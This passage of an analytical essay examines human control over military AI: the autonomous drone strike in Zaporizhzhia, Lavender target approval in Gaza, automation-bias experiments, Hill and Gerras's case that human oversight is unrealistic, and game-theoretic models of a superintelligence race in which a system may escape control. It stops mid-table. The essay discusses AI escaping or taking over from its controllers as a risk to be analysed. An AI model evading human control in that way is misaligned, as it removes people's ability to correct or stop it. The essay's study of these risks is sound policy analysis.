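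How much the software decided is less clear than headlines about a drone that "chose its own target" suggest. Investigators believe that Russia lets AI select the final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). But Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the petrol station. It had no link to a pilot, hit the wall of a building on the way and blew up near people who were sheltering. On that account, people aimed the drone at fuel tanks in a city and software did not pick out three civilians to kill, but nobody could correct the drone's course or call it off.

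A pilot might have avoided the building, but piloted drones often crash too, so the deaths do not prove that autonomy is deadlier than remote control. They do show that a person who launches such a weapon gives up the power to stop it. The operators still decided to attack a petrol station in a city, which was reckless whether a person or software was flying the drone.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for restraint. Once a drone has lost contact, he says, the only human decisions left to judge are those made before the launch, and prosecutors will struggle to show that anyone intended a particular death. He wants a treaty with binding duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that make them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban unpredictable weapons outright. Military planners and their critics can thus agree that nobody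 can steer a jammed drone and still disagree about whether to launch it. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 addressed whether governments could agree on such a treaty.

### Danzig's objection

Hegseth's memorandum, Work's question and the case for drones under jamming all rest on the assumption that a country with better weapons than its rivals is safer. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, challenged it in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He wrote that superiority "is not synonymous with security".

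Danzig argues from the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks that new technologies produce accidents, unforeseen behaviour and opportunities for sabotage when they are complex, opaque and interact with one another. He therefore expected the American military to lose control of some of what it builds. Deterrence, the usual defence of military superiority, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", so it does nothing to stop either side's machines from malfunctioning. Rivals also copy new weapons and may spend less on safety, and each new system adds ways for machines to interact badly. A leader that moves faster exposes everyone to these risks sooner.

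The drone in Zaporizhzhia is a small example of how technology spreads. It carried a computer made by Nvidia, an American company. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the computer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resellers. The United States' lead in making such chips did not keep one out of a Russian weapon.

Hegseth compared the danger of moving too slowly with the danger of imperfect alignment in American systems. If Danzig is right, the comparison should also include the imperfect systems that other countries build in response, because there will be more of them if the United States moves faster. A planner who counts only American failures will underestimate the danger of moving fast.

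Danzig's argument does not show that the United States should slow down. He accepted that the country would keep seeking superiority, and he admitted that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he described, so he could not prove that they outweigh the danger of falling behind. He also thought that the usual remedy, keeping humans in the loop, brought little benefit, and less as the technology advanced. He recommended that the military give more weight to accidents and unintended effects when it plans new systems, and that it work with allies and opponents to reduce them and prepare for those that happen.

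## The claim that human approval is already a formality

Danzig had a low opinion of keeping humans in the loop because he doubted that the person there could do much. The Pentagon had promised that someone would always have the final say over lethal force, but in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he warned that by the time a decision reaches that person, it is probably too late. Others say that humans have already lost control over targeting in practice, because a person has no control when they approve a machine's recommendation in seconds, knowing only what the machine displays.

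Human approval exists formally whenever an attack requires someone's consent. Whether that person has effective control depends on what they know, how long they have and whether they can refuse. Someone whose only information comes from the machine has nothing to check its recommendation against. Better information gives them little more control if they have no time to look at it, or if their superiors would punish a refusal. In June 1980, American duty officers could reject a false warning because they had separate sensor data and enough time to compare it with the warning.

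People can keep effective control of a machine without doing everything by hand. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is responsible for the aircraft but is not flying it. An officer who reviews a list of targets, however, is there to catch the machine's mistakes, and does not do that job if he or she approves the list without checking it.

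### Lavender

The best-known evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen a name or to examine the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The AI Incident Database's copy of the article adds that officers did this despite knowing that about 10 per cent of Lavender's choices were wrong, including some people with no connection to a militant group. Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly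 assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives.

A Lavender user reported handling "dozens" of targets a day at 20 seconds each. At that rate, 50 targets would take less than 17 minutes. If one in ten was wrong, five of the 50 would be errors, and checking the target's sex would catch only those in which the machine had marked a woman. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken a little over eight hours, about one working day. The officer presumably had other duties, but nothing in this account suggests that he or she had as little time to decide as someone facing a missile 90 seconds from impact.

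The Israeli army (IDF) told the Guardian that it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure its officers are supposed to follow.

| | Officers quoted by +972 | The army's stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No requirement to examine the raw intelligence | Analysts must examine each target independently, and a database entry is never enough |
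| Time | About 20 seconds | No minimum stated |
| Who can refuse | An officer who described the job as a "stamp of approval" | The analyst, an authorised intelligence officer and the commander |

These accounts partly fit together, because an army can have strict rules that its officers ignore. But they cannot both be right about whether the army authorised officers to skip the checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts "at least partially consonant" and says the issue is what vetting follows the machine's first look. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later Washington Post reporting and judge that the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*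 concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems, though it also finds that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many names its analysts rejected. If about a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, a careful reviewer should reject roughly a tenth of them. If an analyst almost never rejects a name, either the machine is far more accurate than +972 described or the analyst isn't really reviewing its recommendations.

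Even the official procedure may give analysts less independent information than it seems to. The army says Lavender organises intelligence that analysts have already gathered and categorised. An analyst who checks a name against the same sources can catch a mistake in how Lavender combined them, but not a mistake in the sources. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Analysts would not have fixed those problems by spending more time on each target.

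### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It contributed to two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. An automated aid had made an error, and crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

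Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is prone to these mistakes by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had been extensively tested and whether the suggestion was right.

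Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of those with a middling background and 16 per cent of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to overconfidence among people who know a little. Switching was sometimes the right choice, so these rates show how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

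Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

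Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, and a cadet who keeps that answer has not rejected the advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them. The estimates for wrong advice also include cadets who were already wrong and could not be misled, so the chance that wrong AI advice led a cadet to abandon a right answer was probably somewhat higher than 8.3 per cent.

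The cadets had only seconds to look at each aircraft, yet they resisted most of the bad advice. They had been trained, had identified each aircraft themselves before seeing the machine's answer, and could compare both answers with a picture. A Lavender operator, as +972 described the job, started from the machine's answer and did not have to look at the evidence. How long a person needs depends on the task, and a short review is most worrying when the reviewer has no evidence to check the machine's answer against.

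The experiment did not reproduce the conditions of war. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and cadets are not experienced targeting officers. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, and the experiment could not test whether people miss a threat that the machine fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more of these errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So as a targeting system improves and makes fewer mistakes, its human reviewer becomes less likely to notice the ones that remain.

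### Hill and Gerras's case for empowered machines

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, used the same Lavender testimony to argue against relying on human approval. Their three-part series appeared in September 2024 in War Room, the college's online journal. The second part (Hill and Gerras, 2024) compares officers in a future war to Lucille Ball's character in *I Love Lucy*, who takes a job wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she stuffs the chocolates into her hat and blouse, and the supervisor, seeing none unwrapped, orders the belt to go faster.

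The argument is that sensors and autonomous weapons will produce decisions faster than people can make them. Human approval will become a bottleneck, and officers will find ways around it. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, defer to the AI, or change its settings without permission. Each of these leaves "an illusion of human control" and disrupts a system whose parts depend on one another. Requiring human approval therefore gives an army neither real control nor the full speed of its machines.

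In the final part, *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) conclude that plans to keep a human in the loop of advanced military AI are "unrealistic", and quote Frank Kendall, then the secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would allow people to watch the AI but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene. That would not count even as having a human on the loop, which requires a supervisor who can intervene.

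Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to build "empowered" military AI, which makes lethal decisions by itself, because their working-age populations are shrinking, their rulers distrust their own armies, and they fear the United States. Hill and Gerras think arms control probably won't stop either country. They argue that the United States should therefore lead in developing such AI, partly to shape the rules for it, since "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." Their argument is close to the general case for unilateral deployment, except that they want the machines to beat the best human experts in rigorous tests and think arms control could still prevent a destabilising race.

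They say that one of Russia's and China's motives is fear of an American lead, but the lead they recommend would increase that fear. They also describe a human in the loop as current Pentagon policy for lethal decisions, but Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary?* (2024) points out that the Pentagon has never committed to always having one.

Lavender is also a poor example of what they fear. In their theory, overwhelmed officers improvise shortcuts that their commanders did not intend, but +972 reported that the army had approved this one. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm too much, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them, not with the operator's bias. Critics of the army have reason to find an approved shortcut more damning, but it also means that people with authority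 decided how much checking to do and could have decided differently.

Most importantly, Hill and Gerras apply different standards to people and machines. They insist that nobody should conclude AI can't outperform human experts until good-faith research has failed repeatedly, which they expect would take decades and perhaps trillions of dollars. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first part of the series, they quote the biologist Stephen Jay Gould: "'Impossible' is usually defined by our theories, not given by nature." But they don't ask for a comparable effort to improve human review before giving up on it. Their warning about bottlenecks is plausible, but it's a prediction based on psychology and a television comedy, and armies could test it in exercises.

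### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Critics of rubber-stamping conclude that the rules must require more than a signature. Many call for "meaningful human control", where "meaningful" is meant to exclude approval given without knowledge or time. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should adopt this standard. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) warned that it could be disastrous to assume that any human in, on or near the loop can oversee a complex AI system. A UN expert group's draft text of May 2025 on autonomous weapons would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

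Russia complains that the phrase has no clear legal definition. According to the Arms Control Association, it raised the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Russia does accept that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force.

Russia is right that the phrase is vague, and a vague rule lets every government claim to obey it. But the law of war already relies on terms without numerical definitions. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" harm to civilians, and the Israeli army uses both terms to describe its own rules. Governments would normally agree on a definition while negotiating a treaty, so the lack of one is a reason to negotiate. Russia also objects to so many alternative phrases that negotiators have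 little language left to use.

Holding a person responsible does not define what counts as human control. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." A government can meet that standard with an officer who approves everything, because it can blame the officer for a mistake even if the officer could not have prevented it.

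In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2025) objects that critics of autonomous weapons treat "the human" as almost sacred. Soldiers can be tired, frightened or vengeful, and the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe their computer. This is a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes an attack lawful or humane. It doesn't support having a person merely sign off on attacks, which can add delay without adding any judgment.

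### What better review would take

An army could test its reviewers much as the West Point researchers tested cadets, by slipping known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the officers catch. Governments could then negotiate a required catch rate, which is more precise than the word "meaningful". The army could also vary the data, the review time and the pressure to approve, one at a time, to find out which of them causes officers to miss errors. Reviewers might check more carefully when they suspect a test, so the army would have to insert the errors unannounced during ordinary work.

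The main obstacle to human review is the number of targets. An Israeli intelligence source said that having a human review every target the AI generated in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Whether review is feasible depends on how many targets the army asks for and how many analysts it assigns. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software, matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. An army that assigned another 200 people to check targets would still employ only about a tenth of the old staff.

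Hill and Gerras could answer that against a major power, even well-staffed reviewers would slow attacks enough to lose the war. They may be right about some battles, particularly those in which thousands of machines on each side react to one another. But in Gaza, and in the 2026 American campaign against Iran, where Maven reportedly gave commanders within minutes information that used to take hours or days, the side with the AI largely chose how fast to attack. So if its officers had no time to examine a target, their commanders could have given them more.

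## The claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and what it does to a race

If officers have no time to examine targets, their commander can slow the attack. Some researchers argue that people could not slow down a superintelligence in this way, because it would outthink anyone who tried. Their claim should be useless to anyone who wants to build superintelligence first, and the leading advocates of racing do avoid it.

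### How strong a claim researchers make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted proposals for controlling a superintelligence into two kinds. Developers could limit what it is able to do, for example by shutting it off from the outside world, or they could give it goals that serve people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks neither can work even in principle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he wrote that people "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". He argues that nobody can show that an unpredictable system is always safe, while a fully predictable system would fail in unfamiliar situations and so would not be superintelligent. He also thinks every definition of control either leads to disaster or describes something people would not want.

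These arguments support a weaker conclusion than the one Yampolskiy draws. People control airliners even though nobody can show that an airliner is always safe. He could reply that a single failure with superintelligence might leave no chance to recover, but that would justify demanding extreme reliability without proving that nobody can achieve it. He himself concludes only that the field of AI safety is "unlikely to succeed" in creating a controlled superintelligence.

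*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) bases a similar claim on the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect safety checker could always determine whether a program would harm people. Someone could give it a program that runs a second program and does harm only once the second one stops. The checker's answer would reveal whether the second program stops. Since Turing proved that no program can always determine this, a perfect checker cannot exist. But the proof is about a checker that has to work on every possible program. Developers need to be right only about the one they intend to run, and they can refuse to run any program they can't prove safe.

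Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a position close to Yampolskiy's. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He calls this "essentially unattainable" with superintelligence, for three reasons. First, people would be trying to restrain something faster and more strategic than themselves. Second, the difference in speed would be a problem even if the system were obedient. Aguirre compares the people in charge to a chief executive for whom fifty days of the company's business pass in what feels like one day. Third, competition pushes developers to delegate more and check less.

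Yet Aguirre concedes that control might be technically possible in theory. Developers would have to prove mathematically how their systems behave and increase the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care, which he says would mean reversing present practice almost completely. His claim is therefore about the current course of AI development. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), attributes the danger to combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Developers could avoid that combination and still build systems that are highly intelligent but narrow, or general but constantly supervised.

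Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also attach a condition, though the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits it. They expect human extinction if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Their claim is therefore that control is impossible for now, without specifying for how long.

Other researchers treat control as possible but not yet achieved. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) require AI to stay under direct human control, with duties of loyalty and openness like a professional adviser's, and write as though developers could meet these requirements. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to Fortune (2025). The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence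 until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it, which is a claim that stopping the technology is impossible, not that controlling it is.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. People can sign the statement whether or not they think control is possible. Bengio signed, and he hopes scientists will find a safe design, while someone who agrees with Yampolskiy could sign in the belief that the ban would never end. The number of signatures therefore does not show how many people think control is impossible.

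### What advocates of racing believe

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, and that either side could break out of an agreement too easily. He did not dismiss hopes of control in the same way. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argued that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver" because it could use part of the lead for extra safety work, a plan that makes sense only if such work can succeed.

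Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He has also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, a serious risk but far from a certainty. Hunter Ash, who says he is as far from an "AI safetyist" as anyone can be, argued in 2026 that a country that refrains from building AI could not retaliate if its rival built it secretly. He said the rival wins if it has "achieved decent alignment", so he too assumes control is possible.

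None of these advocates argues for racing on the ground that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and no other prominent advocate appears to either. They generally hold that control is difficult and agreement is impossible, while advocates of a ban believe nearly the reverse. The closest thing to an argument for racing towards an uncontrollable machine is an attitude that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn about. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, though even these officials would be assuming that control will probably hold.

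Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would carry three risks: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. A country that saw its rival nearing superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres to stop it, which could start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen soon, partly because most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But that disbelief also makes policymakers careless about losing control, so a warning that persuades them to be more careful could also make them more afraid of a rival's progress.

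The danger of losing control grows in a race because unsafe AI is quicker to build. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human mental work, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues also point out that, for Aschenbrenner's plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade, intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government. The United States would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is.

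### From the prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust

The argument that countries cannot help racing usually relies on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to stop would not end the race, because a side that believed the promise would have even more to gain by racing. In a trust game, a side races only because it fears that its rival is racing, and it would rather stop if it were sure that the rival had stopped. Which game applies depends on whether a government would keep racing if it knew that its rival had given up.

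Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model of AI races in 2016. In the model, competing teams can cut back on safety to go faster, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. They found that teams skimp more on safety when they know too much about one another's progress. The model treats disaster as never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, so fear of disaster restrains the teams only to a limited extent. Later models drop that assumption.

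*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares what a country gains by accelerating while its rival develops AGI carefully with the harm that both countries expect if either accelerates. Suppose acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and being first is worth 10 units more than being second. The gain is then 20 per cent of 10, or 2 units. If the expected harm is below 2 units, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, careful development by both countries is stable, because neither gains by accelerating alone.

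Mutual acceleration also remains stable in this model, however great the harm. Once one country has accelerated, both suffer the full harm, so the other gains nothing by holding back. Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Those conditions are hard to meet if the companies that move fastest attract the most customers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding new weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the dilemma worse, but adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

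Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive the trust game from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, losing control of it would be catastrophic by definition. Such an advantage would also require a very sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a sudden leap would leave the least time to develop controls. They add that even if control holds, the few people in charge of the superintelligence could overpower their own democracy. A government that believes the case for racing therefore has strong reasons to want no race at all.

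Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust game with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side that held back gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side does.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The numbers are illustrative, but they explain why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive imperfect verification.

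The LessWrong post gives a simple rule for when one game turns into the other. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the trust game begins once the risk of disaster exceeds one in ten. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed one in two. The rule doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country racing against a rival that has stopped is in no danger of losing. Ash had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this rule he is right only about people for whom winning is at least as good as doom is bad. Some may feel that way, and a commenter on the post observed that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly.

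### The model of a moratorium

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute objected to the Future of Life Institute's statement on the grounds that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model to test whether such a pause must go against a country's interests. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the institute that published the statement, and a third, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote the paper on the three risks. These ties don't affect whether the algebra is correct, but they mean the papers are not independent support for a moratorium.

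Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. The values in the table are for equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The frontrunner's lead in capability | 0 |
| W | The winner's advantage; a safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss 1 − W | 1 |
| C | The harm to each state if anyone's superintelligence escapes control, in the same units | varies |
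| σ | Technological uncertainty; the higher it is, the less a lead in capability or speed helps | 0.1 |
| s | The chance that the winner keeps control | 0.85 after racing, 1 after pausing |
| P | A state's chance of winning if both make the same choice; for the frontrunner, 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) | 0.5 |
| B | The speed boost from racing, (1 − s)/σ with the racing value of s | 1.5 |
| Pᴿ | The chance of winning by racing against a state that pauses, P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)) | 0.82 |
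| Pˢ | The chance of winning by pausing against a state that races, P/(P + (1 − P)e^B) | 0.18 |

The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that wins gets 1 if it keeps control and −C if it does not. A state that loses gets 1 − W if its rival keeps control and −C if the rival does not. A state's expected payoff is the average of these payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. With the values above, the four combinations of choices give the following expected payoffs for either state.

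| Choices | Chance of a safe win | Chance that somebody loses control | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% | 0.695 − 0.123C |
| It pauses, the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Consider a state whose rival has paused. By racing it raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and creates a 12.3 per cent risk of catastrophe. This is a good bargain only if C is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 2.7 points and the chance of a safe win by 24.3. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. The general formulas for the two thresholds are:

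- Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
- Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

When C is below 1.6, both states race, although both would be better off if neither did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. If C is 5, for example, a state should pause if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival will pause. That threshold rises to about 79 per cent if C is 2.

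Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing is then less bad. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the formulas, σ measures how much luck decides which of the two states builds superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it.

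In an unequal contest, a leading country that pauses for fear of catastrophe can encourage a weaker one to race, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. It has little to gain from hurrying, so it pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard pauses only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values the laggard races alone, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

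It is hard to say where actual governments fall on this scale. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk of losing control after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates differ widely. They cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived harm is rising. These are signs of concern, but none measures C, so they cannot show whether any government has passed 1.6, let alone 8.9.

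C is also easy to overestimate because of what it means. When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a government that considers total defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that states think exactly this way, yet they expect a trust game. The models reach different results because they assume different payoffs when both sides hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's model, both sides get safety. Roussel and colleagues give each side an even chance of victory or complete defeat, because somebody still builds superintelligence after the pause, so a pause would not much reassure a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction.

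### If racing is certain to lose control

So far, s has been 0.85. Yampolskiy's claim would make it 0 for anyone who races, because the winner would never keep control. Roussel and colleagues do not work through this case, so what follows extends their paper.

A state that races then has no chance of a safe win. If its rival pauses, racing replaces an even chance of a safe win with a near-certain catastrophe. If its rival races, joining in yields −C, while pausing leaves at least some chance that the careful side wins. Pausing is better in both cases for any positive C. A government that thought both sides would certainly lose control would have no reason to race, so an argument for racing cannot consistently assume that no one can control superintelligence.

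When a rival is racing, the advantage of pausing is Pˢ(1 + C), which may be tiny. In the paper's formula, less safety means more speed, so setting s to 0 raises the boost, B, from 1.5 to 10. The pausing state then wins only about one contest in 22,000, compared with 18 per cent if B stays at 1.5. So a government that believes Yampolskiy has no reason to race, but its restraint may do almost nothing to protect it from a rival that disagrees. It would want to stop the rival by persuasion, treaty or force. Yudkowsky drew that conclusion in 2023, when he wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

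A risk of losing control well below certainty can also give states reason to pause. If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1) and the boost stays at 1.5, two states can sustain a mutual pause once a racer's risk of losing control exceeds about 19 per cent. Above about 47 per cent, pausing is better even if the rival races. Advocates of restraint therefore have little to gain by insisting that control is impossible.

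### If each side trusts only its own control

The calculation changes if a government believes the warning about its rival but not about itself. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is 90 per cent confident that it can control its own superintelligence, so building one carries a 10 per cent risk to human survival. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers either result, Chinese dominance or a loss of control, as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about survival will therefore build, but it would abstain if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

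Roussel and colleagues assume that both sides have the same chance of keeping control when they race. In a second extension of their model, each state thinks it has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival has none, with the speed boost still at 1.5. If both race, a state's expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.575C. If it pauses while the rival races, the payoff is 0.182 − 0.818C. Racing is better by about 0.24(1 + C), which is about 0.5 when C is 1 and about 2.7 when C is 10. A government that fears an uncontrolled machine more therefore has a stronger incentive to race.

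The upper threshold of 8.9 disappears, because no amount of fear makes it sensible to pause alone. A mutual pause can still hold if C is above 1.6, as long as each state believes the other will use the pause to make its system safe. But it requires much more trust, since when C is 5 a state has to be about 78 per cent sure that its rival will pause, compared with 20 per cent before. If a state expects the rival's system to escape control even after a pause, racing is better by about 0.19(1 + C) even when the rival pauses, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma at every level of fear.

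This combination of beliefs is probably common. The American lead that Aschenbrenner argues for improves safety only if the United States would take more care with it than the country in second place. Engineers also know their own precautions better than a rival's, which they may never have seen. A warning that "AI cannot be controlled" may therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether officials think it applies to their own laboratories.

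As a remedy, Rendall and colleagues propose that states share what they learn about safety with their rivals. Each state has an interest in doing so because none gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. In the model, such help raises the rival's s, so distrust of the rival's engineers is no longer a reason to race. Sharing would be harder to justify if the engineers' methods also made the rival's system faster or more capable.

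### What a pause achieves

Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as completely safe, in that whoever wins after pausing is certain to keep control. This assumes that control is attainable and that the pause lasts long enough to attain it, which the researchers dispute. The October 2025 statement comes closest to justifying the assumption, because its ban would end only once scientists agreed that the problem was solved. A delay until a fixed year could end before they had solved it.

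The results depend heavily on this assumption. The next table shows the thresholds if some risk remains after a pause, with two equal states, a 15 per cent risk from racing and the boost still at 1.5.

| Risk of losing control after a pause | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
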